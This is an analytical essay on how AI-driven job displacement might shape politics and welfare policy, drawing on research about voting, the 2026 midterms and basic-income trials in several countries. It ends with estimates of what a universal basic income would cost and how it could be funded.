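Comparing places can't show whether the people who lost out were the ones who voted differently. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). A voter's present job is a poor guide to their exposure to robots, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a van. The researchers therefore estimated exposure from the job each person would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines could do that job, and how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed people gave more support to radical-right parties, even after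 the researchers allowed for other explanations, such as hostility to immigrants.

Robots mostly displaced manual workers, but AI is best at office work. Kinder thinks a backlash from professionals would be faster and larger. A worker who goes from $60,000 in a factory to $35,000 in a warehouse loses 42 percent of her pay, while one who goes from $250,000 to $50,000 loses 80 percent, often after years of study and with debts to repay. By Kinder's count, American manufacturing lost roughly 8 million jobs over three decades, while the whole economy added more than five times as many. She suspects politicians were slow to respond partly because they rarely saw the towns that suffered, whereas displaced lawyers and consultants would be their neighbours, donors and children.

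Her argument is good evidence about speed but not about who would benefit. Well-connected professionals might win protection for their own occupations and nothing for call-centre staff. Where these professionals live could also weaken their political influence. Bove (2026) reports in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem* that the American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. If residents of these counties move further towards the Democrats, who already win there, they change few election results, though they may change whom the party nominates.

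In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political scientist Andy Hall (2026) predicts that anxiety will turn into a backlash, meaning concrete demands for punitive policies, if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He admits that the threshold is arbitrary, but it draws on estimates that a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point.

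Most of that lost support must come from people who still have jobs. Two percent of the labour force is a little over 1 percent of American adults. If half of these people had voted for the president's party and all of that half switched, its share would fall by only about 0.6 points, compared with Hall's two points. One explanation, from research he cites, is that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing. A nurse with a secure job may change her vote because her son can't find work.

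The estimates come from periods when unemployment rose as output fell or slowed, so they may be a poor guide to unemployment that rises during a boom. Voters might be less angry because the government has money to help them, or angrier because others are visibly getting rich. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030, even if AI advances rapidly. That rise from 4 percent in November 2026 would just reach Hall's threshold.

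### AI and the 2026 midterm elections

Americans already expect something like a boom without jobs. In October 2026, CivicScience polled more than 7,300 adults about AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). People who thought AI would speed up economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but people who thought it would not create jobs outnumbered those who thought it would by 30.4 points.

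Few people based their vote on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue, less than 0.5 percent said AI or data centres mattered most to their vote, while 22 percent said the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 1 percent of voters said AI had driven their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

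Democrats won control of Congress, and some journalists attributed this partly to opposition to AI. According to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 strong supporters of AI among the 15 House Republicans known to have lost when it went to press. That count means little without the proportion of AI supporters among the Republicans who kept their seats. A simpler explanation for the result is that most voters were exhausted and exasperated by President Trump, according to the survey in PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

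Local votes on data centres are stronger evidence, because people were voting on the buildings themselves. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 ballot contests, and Mills quotes law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But residents also worried about electricity bills and water, and people often oppose large buildings near their homes. Jobs came up in Cygnal's focus groups, where participants called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". That sounds like a complaint about what the buildings offer the town, and it doesn't show that voters blamed AI for lost wages.

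AI probably rarely decided how people voted for Congress, but it added to worries that did. Hashim and colleagues report that Democratic campaign guidance mentioned AI or data centres in almost half of the key House races, usually in connection with tax breaks, which suggests the party thought voters cared about the subject. After the results, Hashim (2026) still judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures, though he expected the new Congress to regulate it more strictly.

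Many people feared that their prospects were blocked. At the panel Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, described young union members in Michigan who were anxious about the careers they were starting. Some feared they would spend years training and go into debt for it, only for AI to take the jobs. When asked what policymakers should do for them, Mamo said nobody had a robust set of answers yet. Unemployment was 4 percent, so the election could not show how voters would react to mass job losses.

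### Sterri's transition paradox

Elections matter only if voters can still make governments act, and the philosopher Aksel Braanen Sterri doubts that they could once machines had replaced most workers. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, an undated essay that cites research from 2021, Sterri argues that it is easy to name something that could replace wages, such as a basic income funded by taxes on companies and property, but hard to explain how a country would come to adopt it.

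His argument goes as follows:

1. Welfare states, limits on working hours and free schooling were not gifts. Ordinary people won them through long struggles, often with trade unions in the lead, and they won the vote in much the same way.
2. They succeeded largely because they could stop production by striking. It also helped that elites feared revolution, especially after 1917, and that full employment made workers hard to replace.
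3. Automation takes this power away. A strike by people whose work machines can do costs employers little, and the unemployed compete for the jobs that remain, which lowers pay and weakens unions.
4. Government revenue falls as well, because it comes largely from taxes on wages and consumption. Without pressure to tax capital instead, politicians are more likely to cut spending.
5. So the more workers AI replaces, the more people need new institutions and the less able they are to get them.

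Sterri calls this the transition paradox. He adds that governments did little to tax capital and land even when unions were at their strongest. He doubts that the vote would be enough, because unemployed people may fail to organise or may blame immigrants. If the country no longer needs ordinary people to defend it or produce its wealth, he sees no guarantee that they would keep the vote.

The third step is too simple for partial automation. Suppose 1,000 dockers run a port that earns £1 million a day. If they all strike, the owners lose £1 million a day. If machines then replace 950 of them, the owners lose nothing when those 950 stay at home, but the remaining 50 can still close the port. They may even find it easier to strike, since 50 people can organise more easily than 1,000. But they may strike for their own pay and not for benefits for the other 950. Workers lose the power to close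 the port only when machines can do the last essential tasks.

Strikes are not the only form of pressure. Farmers with threshing machines no longer needed many of the Swing rioters in winter, yet Caprettini and Voth cite research that the riots ushered in a period of institutional reform. The rioters themselves gained little from it, since Parliament extended the vote in 1832 mostly to middle-class men and made poor relief harsher two years later. Older Americans did better in the 1930s. The Townsend movement, which Hall lists among the pressures behind the New Deal, campaigned for generous pensions, and Congress created Social Security in 1935. The movement's retired supporters could vote but not strike, though they had allies among workers who could strike.

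Sterri is more hopeful in his later work about what displaced people could achieve. *Automation and its Discontents*, a 2025 article he co-wrote, argues that widespread job losses could mobilise labour movements around the world and build pressure for a lasting ban on risky AI development. The two positions are compatible if the movement acts early, while many displaced workers still have friends and relatives whose work the economy needs, but the paradox applies in full if the movement waits until automation is nearly complete.

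### Would rich democracies share the output anyway?

Sterri attributes the opposing view to the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018). On this account, people want more education, healthcare and social insurance as they get richer. Most rich countries are democracies, which respond to what citizens want, so social spending rises with income. If AI made a country much richer while millions lost their jobs, politicians would find new ways to tax and redistribute wealth, either out of duty or because voters demanded it.

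The pattern Pinker describes is real, but its cause is unclear. In almost every country that became rich, employers also needed a growing number of skilled workers, who could organise and strike. National income and workers' power rose together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which of them raised social spending. Automation would separate the two for the first time on a large scale.

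In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht takes a position between two extremes. He calls Sterri's kind of view the "thin veneer", because it treats welfare and democracy as a coating over hard bargaining power. The opposite view is the "deep utopia", in which people share willingly once there is enough. Leicht grants that social spending kept rising even when armies became smaller and more technological, which should have made the threat of popular violence less effective. This is some evidence against the thin veneer.

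Leicht does not expect full automation soon. He thinks existing institutions would cope quite well just after it and then decay. Habit would keep tax offices, courts and pension systems running at first. But people support these institutions partly because most people work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help themselves. If a small class of owners lived apart from everyone else, later owners might start to ask why they were paying. Cuts would come gradually, and people no longer needed for production would have no means of reversing them. Leicht argues that these people's spending wouldn't protect them either, because owners could stop paying the transfers that fund it and spend the money themselves.

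He cites America's cuts to foreign aid as evidence that even small transfers are vulnerable. The cuts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the recipients lived abroad and couldn't vote in American elections. Citizens who receive a payment can vote to protect it as long as elections remain fair. His mechanism is still plausible over a generation or two, because it requires only that voters and politicians care less about one another when they have never worked together.

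### Sudden and slow losses

How fast people lose income may affect how much help they get. Suppose two towns each have 100 workers who earn £3,000 a month. In one, three workers lose their jobs this year. In the other, 12 workers move over ten years to jobs that pay a quarter less. Total wages end up £9,000 a month lower in both towns. In the first, unemployment rises by three percentage points, reporters visit and the government announces a relief fund. The second town's unemployment rate doesn't change, so its losses may attract less attention and less help.

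This is why Imas counted slow losses among the worst cases when he spoke to Patel. But governments design emergency relief to end. The extra unemployment benefits that Congress approved during Covid expired in 2021. A worker whose occupation has permanently disappeared would need help for much longer, so a sudden shock would still require permanent institutions.

Rapid job loss also makes unrest more likely. Caprettini and Voth contrast the threshing machines with the gradual loss of jobs among telephone operators, and conclude that rapid job losses concentrated in one region can quickly lead to violence. A sudden shock could therefore bring riots as well as faster relief. Gradual losses cause less unrest, but they may weaken workers' power more. If each year's school leavers find slightly worse jobs and unions lose a few members at a time, the people affected may never all have the same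 reason to act at the same time.

Hall expects a sudden backlash to produce harsher policies than AI companies have proposed, including bans on AI in particular sectors and much higher taxes. He doubts that companies could prevent this by designing a generous settlement, because the affected people would have had no part in negotiating it. He agrees with Sterri that lasting settlements come out of conflict, but he is more confident that displaced people would have enough power to force a settlement.

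### What evidence would separate these views

Total social spending is a poor test, because it rises automatically when more people claim benefits. If unemployment goes from 4 to 8 percent and spending on the unemployed rises by half, each unemployed person gets a quarter less. A better measure is what a person without work receives, as a share of average income, in a country where output is growing and the labour share is falling. The three views predict different paths for this measure.

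| View | First years after large job losses | Decades later |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker, as Sterri describes him | Holds steady or rises | Holds steady or rises |
| Leicht | Holds steady | Falls |
| Sterri | Falls as workers lose bargaining power | Stays low |

Evidence from the first few years could count heavily against Sterri's view, but it can't distinguish between Pinker's and Leicht's. Researchers could learn more by comparing countries with similar incomes and job losses but different union strength. If benefits hold up equally well where unions are weak, voting matters more than Sterri thinks. Researchers would also need to check whether governments replace lost wage tax revenue with taxes on capital, since governments could fund benefits by borrowing for a while.

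Oil-rich monarchies offer a rough comparison, because their governments get much of their money without relying on citizens' work. Kuwait and Qatar give citizens generous benefits, even though a strike by those citizens would do little damage to oil or gas revenue. That counts against the claim that only people who can strike receive a share. But citizens there have far less control over their government than voters in a democracy, and the migrants who do most of the work receive much less. People can evidently keep an income without much political power, at least while their rulers see a benefit in paying them.

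## Basic income as a bridge for displaced workers

A government could support displaced workers by sending everyone the same sum each month, known as a universal basic income (UBI). A UBI might one day be a permanent income for people whose work nobody needs, but it could also be a bridge for people who lose their wages while automation is still partial. The bridge is harder to design because hospitals still need nurses during the transition, and displaced workers still have mortgages they took out on their old pay.

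### What counts as a basic income

*About basic income*, published by the educational charity Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), defines basic income as "a periodic cash payment unconditionally delivered to all on an individual basis", without a means test or a work requirement. This excludes one-off grants, food vouchers, benefits paid to households, pensions (which aren't universal) and unemployment benefit (which comes with conditions). The definition sets no amount, so £10 a month would qualify. A payment large enough to live on is called a full basic income, and anything smaller is called a partial one.

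People also use the name for schemes that meet only some of these conditions. The IMF (2018) noted that "universal basic income" experiments included payments to a group of unemployed Finns and to randomly chosen households in California. Most American pilots provide a guaranteed income, which the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* describes as regular, unconditional cash for selected residents of a community. The 19th (2024) counted more than 150 such programmes since 2018, with over 50,000 recipients.

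Several other proposals are easy to confuse with UBI:

- A guaranteed minimum income goes only to people who have too little to live on, and tops them up to a set level.
- A negative income tax pays a fixed sum to someone with no income and shrinks as income rises, until the person pays tax instead.
- Wage insurance covers part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one.
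- Universal basic services are things like childcare and bus travel that the state provides free to everyone.
- "Universal high income" is Elon Musk's name for an income that would end poverty and make saving unnecessary.

### A programmer, a nurse and a shareholder

Suppose a programmer earned £4,500 a month until AI took over her work. Her mortgage costs £1,500 a month. After some time without work, she finds an office job at £1,600. A nurse earns £2,600 and is still in demand. A retired man gets £6,000 a month from his shares.

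The table gives the monthly payment each would receive under a UBI of £1,000, a minimum income that tops people up to £1,000, a negative income tax that starts at £1,000 and shrinks by 50p for every pound of income, and wage insurance that replaces half of the lost pay. It leaves out the taxes that would fund these schemes.

| Scheme | Programmer, out of work | Programmer, in the new job | Nurse | Shareholder |
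|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Guaranteed minimum income | £1,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Negative income tax | £1,000 | £200 | £0 | £0 |
| Wage insurance | £0 | £1,450 | £0 | £0 |

While the programmer is out of work, no scheme in the table covers even her mortgage. Once she has the new job, wage insurance helps her most, but it usually runs out. An American scheme for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, but the men in Davis and von Wachter's study of mass layoffs had lower earnings for 20 years.

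Wage insurance does nothing for a graduate who never got a first job, because she has no old wage to insure. So far, AI seems to have affected young people like her the most. A nurse whose pay falls because displaced workers crowd into nursing gets nothing either, because she has kept her job. A UBI pays both of them, and no official has to decide whether AI caused their losses.

A minimum income costs the least, but governments often apply the means test to the whole household. If the programmer lives with the nurse and the limit for a couple is £2,000, the nurse's wage disqualifies them both, even though their joint income has fallen by 63 percent. BIEN's condition that payments go to individuals avoids this.

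The UBI looks wasteful because the shareholder gets as much as the programmer. Taxes can reverse that. Under the negative income tax, someone with an income of y receives

£1,000 − 0.5 × y

and pays tax if the result is negative. A UBI of £1,000 combined with a 50 percent tax on all other income has exactly the same effect. The nurse would receive £1,000 and pay £1,300, and the shareholder would receive £1,000 and pay £3,000. The practical difference is speed. A UBI arrives every month whatever happens, while a tax office has to learn that the programmer has lost her job before it can raise her payment.

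How much a person gains from free services depends on which ones they use. If childcare costs £900 a month, making it free saves a parent with a small child £900 a month and saves a shareholder with no young children nothing. Free services also protect people from the Baumol effect, because the state covers the rising pay of carers and teachers. But they don't give a displaced programmer the cash to pay her mortgage.

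Musk's universal high income is not in the table because he has not given an amount. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes his forecast that work will be optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15. Until then, output limits how large the payment can be. If an economy produces £4,000 a month per adult, no tax can fund £4,500 for every adult. Universal high income describes life after the transition, so it does not help the programmer during it.

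### A flat payment while prices fall slowly

A flat payment stays the same, while a displaced worker's shortfall is largest at the start. Take the earlier example of a worker whose pay halves from £4,000 to £2,000, while the goods that make up 40 percent of her spending get 15 percent cheaper each year. Rent and human-provided services cost the same as before. After t years, she is short each month by

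£400 + £1,600 × 0.85^t

With a UBI of £1,000, she would still be £760 a month short at the end of the first year and £235 short at the end of the fourth. The payment would cover the gap only after about six years, and by then she would have had to find more than £24,500 from savings, loans or moving to a smaller home. After that, the payment would be more than she needs to keep her old standard of living.

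A payment that began at £2,000 and shrank as goods got cheaper would fit the needs of the programmer in the table better, but it would no longer be the same for everyone. A government could instead combine a UBI with temporary wage insurance, which would bring her income in her new job to £4,050 a month, or 90 percent of her old pay. Either way, the part of the payment meant for rent and care has to keep up with rents and wages.

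### Three years of cash in Texas and Illinois

The most detailed evidence on how people respond to a payment of this size comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago received $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, and their household income had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the $1,000 payment raised it by roughly 40 percent. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

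Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by around 29 cents, so a $1,000 payment raised its total income by about $710.

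Most of the extra time went on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and could rule out wage gains of more than 60 cents an hour, although advocates of UBI often hope that cash will let people hold out for a better job or retrain. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. Recipients in their twenties may have studied more, but that result is too uncertain to rely on. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did.

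Basic income may affect people like the programmer differently. Among recipients with a bachelor's degree, earnings from employment didn't fall, while those without one accounted for most of the reduction in work. Vivalt and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, and the graduates in their sample had low incomes to begin with.

Recipients spent most of the money. Miller estimates in *New Research* that they spent 44 to 55 cents of each dollar on things people use up quickly, such as food, and 21 to 26 cents on longer-lasting goods, after correcting for purchases that people forget to report. They used almost none of the money to reduce debt. Credit scores rose, but bankruptcies and foreclosures didn't change. Nearly four in five participants rented their homes, so the foreclosure result is weak evidence of what would happen to a displaced worker with a mortgage.

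*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in recipients' stress and food security, but these soon faded. Recipients used hospitals and dentists more, but neither their own reports nor clinical tests showed better physical health. Mental health was no better after the first year, and gains in life satisfaction also faded, so a one-year trial would have shown much better results.

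### Finland and Germany

The Finnish government tested whether unemployed people would work more if they could keep their benefit after finding a job. In 2017 and 2018 it paid €560 a month to 2,000 people chosen at random from those on minimum unemployment benefits. They couldn't decline to take part. The payment replaced a benefit of about the same size, so someone who stayed out of work was no richer, but recipients no longer had to look for work.

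Under the old rules, someone who took a job at €2,000 a month lost an average of 65.5 percent of the wage to taxes and lower benefits, leaving a gain of €690. Under the basic income, the loss was 42.5 percent and the gain €1,150. Even so, *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) found that recipients worked only 1.5 days more in the first year than the control group, which averaged 49 days. The range of uncertainty ran from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more.

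In the second year the difference was 6.6 days, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for ordinary benefits, which affected the control group more. According to *Results of the basic income experiment*, a summary by VATT, the Finnish institute that evaluated the trial, Hämäläinen concluded that bureaucracy and weak financial incentives were not what kept some of these people out of work. Many of them had little education or had been unemployed for a long time. A programmer is better qualified, but if employers no longer want her skills, a stronger financial incentive to work won't get her hired either.

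Finnish recipients reported less depression and loneliness than the control group. Official records support these answers, which gratitude for the payment might have made more positive. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* reports that recipients used fewer psychiatric drugs and made fewer mental-health visits to primary care during the trial. These effects largely faded once the payments stopped.

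A German pilot gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. About 140,000 private donors paid for it, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. The recipients were 21 to 40 years old, lived alone and already had an income of at least €1,100 a month, KVIA reports. Bernard, Bohmann and colleagues found no change in whether the recipients had a job. A few seem to have moved to part-time work, though this could be chance, and slightly more took up training or education.

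Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues report in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* that the German recipients also saved about a third of the money. The American recipients saved hardly any. Saving was probably easier for the Germans because they had a steady income and no children to support. In a companion study, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues found that the German recipients had better mental health, slept better and felt more in control of their lives. The pilot was so small that it could easily have missed a modest effect on work.

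### Kenya and Alaska

Trials that pay only selected individuals can't show what happens when all their neighbours get the money too. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* describes a trial in 295 Kenyan villages, where the charity GiveDirectly pays whole villages. In 44 of them, every adult receives about $0.75 a day for 12 years, enough for the most basic needs. Adults in 80 villages received the same amount for two years, and 100 villages received nothing. The remaining villages received a lump sum equivalent to the two years of payments.

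Banerjee, Faye and colleagues surveyed the villages after about two years for *Universal Basic Income* (2023). The villages with the 12-year promise had 25 percent more businesses outside farming, and those businesses' revenues after costs had nearly doubled. People worked as many hours as before but moved from wage labour on farms to working for themselves. They ate better and reported less depression.

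Villages with the two-year payment grew less than those promised payments for 12 years, although both had received about the same amount by then. People who trusted the payment to continue could take more risks with it. The lump sum did at least as much for local business as the 12-year promise, probably because it let people buy stock or equipment at once. A displaced worker who wants to retrain or move house also needs money up front. But a lump sum did less for people's mental health, and someone who spends it on the wrong course has nothing left to live on.

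Alaska has the longest experience with a universal payment. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund that invests its oil revenue. The 2019 dividend was $1,606, or $134 a month, which makes it a very partial basic income. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states and found no fall in the share of people with a job, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs and offset any drop in employment from people choosing to work less.

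### Care workers' pay and tenants' rent

A payment that lets carers work less could raise the wage employers need to offer. In the American trial, the lowest wage recipients would accept didn't change significantly. But the recipients were 1,000 people among millions of workers, and a Dallas care home could easily replace anyone who left. In the Kenyan villages everyone received the payment, and wages rose in farming and construction. Employers there seem to have hired people from outside the villages, which must have limited the rise. Under a national scheme, employers could hire people who don't receive the payment only by recruiting abroad.

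Suppose a UBI led all carers to cut their hours by 5 percent, about as much as the Americans did. If the price elasticity of demand for care is 0.5, hourly pay would rise from £20 to

£20 × (1/0.95)^(1/0.5) = £22.16

A payment of £1,000 would then buy 45 hours of care instead of 50. The price would rise less if some carers worked longer again because of the better pay, or if displaced office workers applied for the jobs. It would rise more if patients spent part of their own UBI on extra care. Carers would gain from the higher price and patients would lose some of the benefit, but the amounts are small compared with the programmer's loss.

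Rents are a greater worry where builders can't add homes. Tenants who all receive a UBI can use it to bid up rents, just as they can with money saved on cheap goods. Landlords would capture less of the payment if builders could put up more flats, or if the taxes that fund it left richer residents with less to spend on housing. Tenants who no longer depend on a local job could also move somewhere cheaper. In the American trial, 43 percent of the control group moved house, and the payment raised the likelihood of moving by 4.1 percentage points.

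The Kenyan evidence on prices is mixed. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households, worth over 15 percent of local GDP in total. Prices barely rose, and each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, as recipients spent the money at their neighbours' shops and farms. Banerjee and colleagues didn't detect a change in consumer prices either, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial one. However, people's valuations of their land rose by more than the cash they had received, partly because of new buildings and probably also because people believed the village had become a better place to live.

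Villagers who own their land gain when its value rises, while a tenant in London or Dallas would face higher rent. Shops in rural Kenya could also meet the extra demand by ordering more stock, but landlords in a full city can't add homes that way. None of these trials paid everyone in a crowded city enough to live on, so nobody knows how much of a basic income landlords there would take by raising rents.

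### Paying people when jobs are scarce

All the trials took place while most people who wanted work could find it, and the Americans who worked less had mostly chosen to. When 100 people are competing for 90 jobs, employment need not fall if a payment leads five of them to stop looking. Shorter hours would therefore reduce output less during mass displacement than the American results suggest, except in jobs such as nursing that still lack workers.

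How a basic income is funded also affects people's incentive to work. Nobody in Dallas or Berlin paid higher taxes to fund the local trial. A national UBI would need much more tax, and if part of it fell on wages, people would have less reason to work than the trial participants had. Alaska avoids this problem because oil revenue funds its dividend, and a country could do the same by taxing the owners of AI.

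The effect of most trials' short duration is harder to judge. Someone who expects the money to stop after three years may keep a job for safety, or may take a break while the payments last. The American recipients seem to have been catching up with the control group towards the end, when they searched harder for work. The 12-year promise to Kenyan villages partly avoids this problem, but a farmer's decision to open a shop there is a poor guide to what an accountant would do in a shrinking profession.

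The results on happiness apply least well to displaced workers, because the American and German recipients got cash on top of whatever they already earned. A displaced worker gets it in place of a career, and could be much less happy with the same £1,000 than those recipients were.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that a UBI is either too small to live on or too expensive. Raising the payment from £1,000 to £1,500 would let the unemployed programmer pay her mortgage, though not buy food. The nurse and the shareholder would also get an extra £500 each, so the government would spend £1,500 to get £500 to her. Supporters reply that taxes can take the money back from the other two, which makes a UBI equivalent to a negative income tax. This would avoid the waste, but it requires high tax rates, and the programmer still couldn't afford her old life. A UBI makes more sense as a floor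 for everyone, with wage insurance on top for people who have lost a lot.

The objection that people will work less has some support. Between 1968 and 1980, the US government ran four trials of a negative income tax, and participants worked less, with larger reductions among women. Those trials had serious flaws, including participants under-reporting their income, but the OpenResearch study also found that recipients worked less. Supporters usually reply that the reductions are modest, and that means-tested benefits discourage work more because people lose them when they earn. Vivalt and colleagues add that recipients' choices show how much they value time away from work. That time is a real benefit to them, but it doesn't help people who depend on their work, such as patients who need a carer.

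Other critics fear that UBI would make recipients dependent on whoever pays for it. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson suspects that some technologists favour UBI because they think most people's efforts are worth little. If they later found they couldn't afford to keep everyone alive, she writes, they could "just cut off the spigot". Employment, by contrast, gives people security because others depend on them, she argues.

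Her guess about motives is speculation, but the danger doesn't depend on it. Alaska's governor halved the dividend in 2016 to help close a budget gap, even though nearly every voter received it. Supporters can answer that employees also depend on someone who may stop paying them, and that universal payments have more defenders than benefits for the poor. This answer is good while voters control the government, but weaker if Sterri is right that people lose political power along with their jobs. In that case, owning a share of AI might be safer than receiving a monthly payment.

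Finally, a payment can't replace the purpose that many people find in work. Bryson argues that employment also binds a local community together. The American trial gives her some support, since recipients spent most of their free time on leisure and were soon no happier than the control group. German recipients, however, spent more time with friends and gave more to others. A UBI also doesn't stop anyone from working, and it could let the programmer teach children to code for very little pay. It would be unfair to reject a payment for providing only money when a displaced worker may otherwise have neither money nor a job, but someone who misses her colleagues will also need something else.

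### Proposals and programmes in late 2026

No country pays a full universal basic income. Iran has a partial one, as Mongolia did from 2010 to 2012. Alaska still pays its dividend, and GiveDirectly's 12-year payments in Kenya should continue until about 2030.

German leaders are taking the idea more seriously. Andrea Nahles, who heads the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over the next 15 years, though a similar number of new ones may appear. According to Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz, once wary of UBI, now thinks the question deserves serious consideration, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested that a basic income could cushion the disruption. Neither statement commits the government to an amount or a date.

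Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own, Knight reports. He prefers to give people a share in what AI produces, through a public wealth fund or an allotment of computing power. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) warns that technology leaders could use a guaranteed payment to win public acceptance of AI while they keep the ownership and most of the gains. If the programmer received an allotment of computing power, she would have to find a buyer for it before she could use it to pay her mortgage.

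Another proposal, the "automation dividend", would tax part of the productivity gains from AI to support displaced workers. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) notes that countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines have many workers in call centres and data processing, and often little social protection. A national tax would help these workers least, because most of the companies that profit from replacing them are abroad.

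*Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs and wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale, he would add long-term income support such as a UBI, possibly funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

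This order makes sense for workers who quickly find another job, since wage insurance gives them more than a UBI would. But it leaves out people who don't find one, including graduates looking for their first job. A government might need several years of data to be sure that the fall in demand for labour was permanent, and the programmer would owe the lender £1,500 every month during that time.

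## Paying for transfers, sharing ownership and slowing automation

A government that wants to support displaced workers has to raise the money while wages, which supply much of its tax revenue, are shrinking. It could tax other things, give people part ownership of the machines, or slow automation until workers can adjust.

### What $12,000 a year would cost

Paying every adult in the United States $12,000 a year, as much as recipients got in the OpenResearch trial, would cost $3.24 trillion a year, since the country has roughly 270 million adults. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) put the current-account deficit for the last quarter of 2025 at $190.7 billion, or 2.4 percent of GDP, which implies an annual GDP of about $31.8 trillion. Prices have risen since then, and *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) reports real growth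 at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, so GDP is now probably about $33 trillion. The gross cost would therefore be 9.8 percent of GDP.

Recipients would pay much of that money back in tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, put personal income at roughly 80 percent of GDP, so a flat tax on personal income would have to be 12.3 percent to fund the whole scheme. The table divides adults into five groups of equal size, with invented income shares that roughly resemble the American distribution.

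| Group of adults | Share of all income | Payment | Extra tax | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 4% | $12,000 | $2,400 | $9,600 |
| Second fifth | 9% | $12,000 | $5,400 | $6,600 |
| Middle fifth | 14% | $12,000 | $8,400 | $3,600 |
| Fourth fifth | 23% | $12,000 | $13,800 | −$1,800 |
| Richest fifth | 50% | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 |

For every five adults, one from each group, the government pays out $60,000 and takes $40,200 of it back from the people who received it. The other $19,800 is the net cost, the amount that moves from richer people to poorer ones. Nationally, this is about $1.07 trillion, or 3.2 percent of GDP.

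Critics of UBI tend to quote the gross figure and supporters the net one. The net figure measures how much income changes hands, but the gross figure determines the tax rate. Everyone would pay another 12.3 cents in tax on each extra dollar they earned. American taxes are now about 25 percent of GDP, so the scheme would raise them by about two-fifths unless it replaced existing benefits.

If GDP doubled while prices and the population stayed the same, the cost of the payment as a share of GDP would halve. The net cost also depends on who gets the new income.

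| Cost as a share of GDP | GDP today | GDP doubles, income shares unchanged | GDP doubles, richest fifth gets all other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | 9.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Net | 3.2% | 1.6% | 3.9% |

In the last column, four in five adults have no income besides the payment, so they pay back nothing. The rich therefore have to give up a larger share of GDP than they would today, even though the economy is twice as big. These figures assume the payment stays at $12,000. If it rose in line with GDP, as it might have to for people who spend most of it on rent and care, it would cost 9.8 percent of GDP however rich the country became.

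### Why tax revenue can lag behind growth

A bigger economy brings in more tax at the same rates, but revenue may grow more slowly than output. Most EU countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital, and automation moves income from wages to capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) calculates average EU tax rates of 37.0 percent on labour and 19.6 percent on capital in 2023. (This is the economist Spencer Bastani, not the writer Aaron Bastani.) At these rates, governments lose €17.40 in tax for every €100 that moves from wages to capital income.

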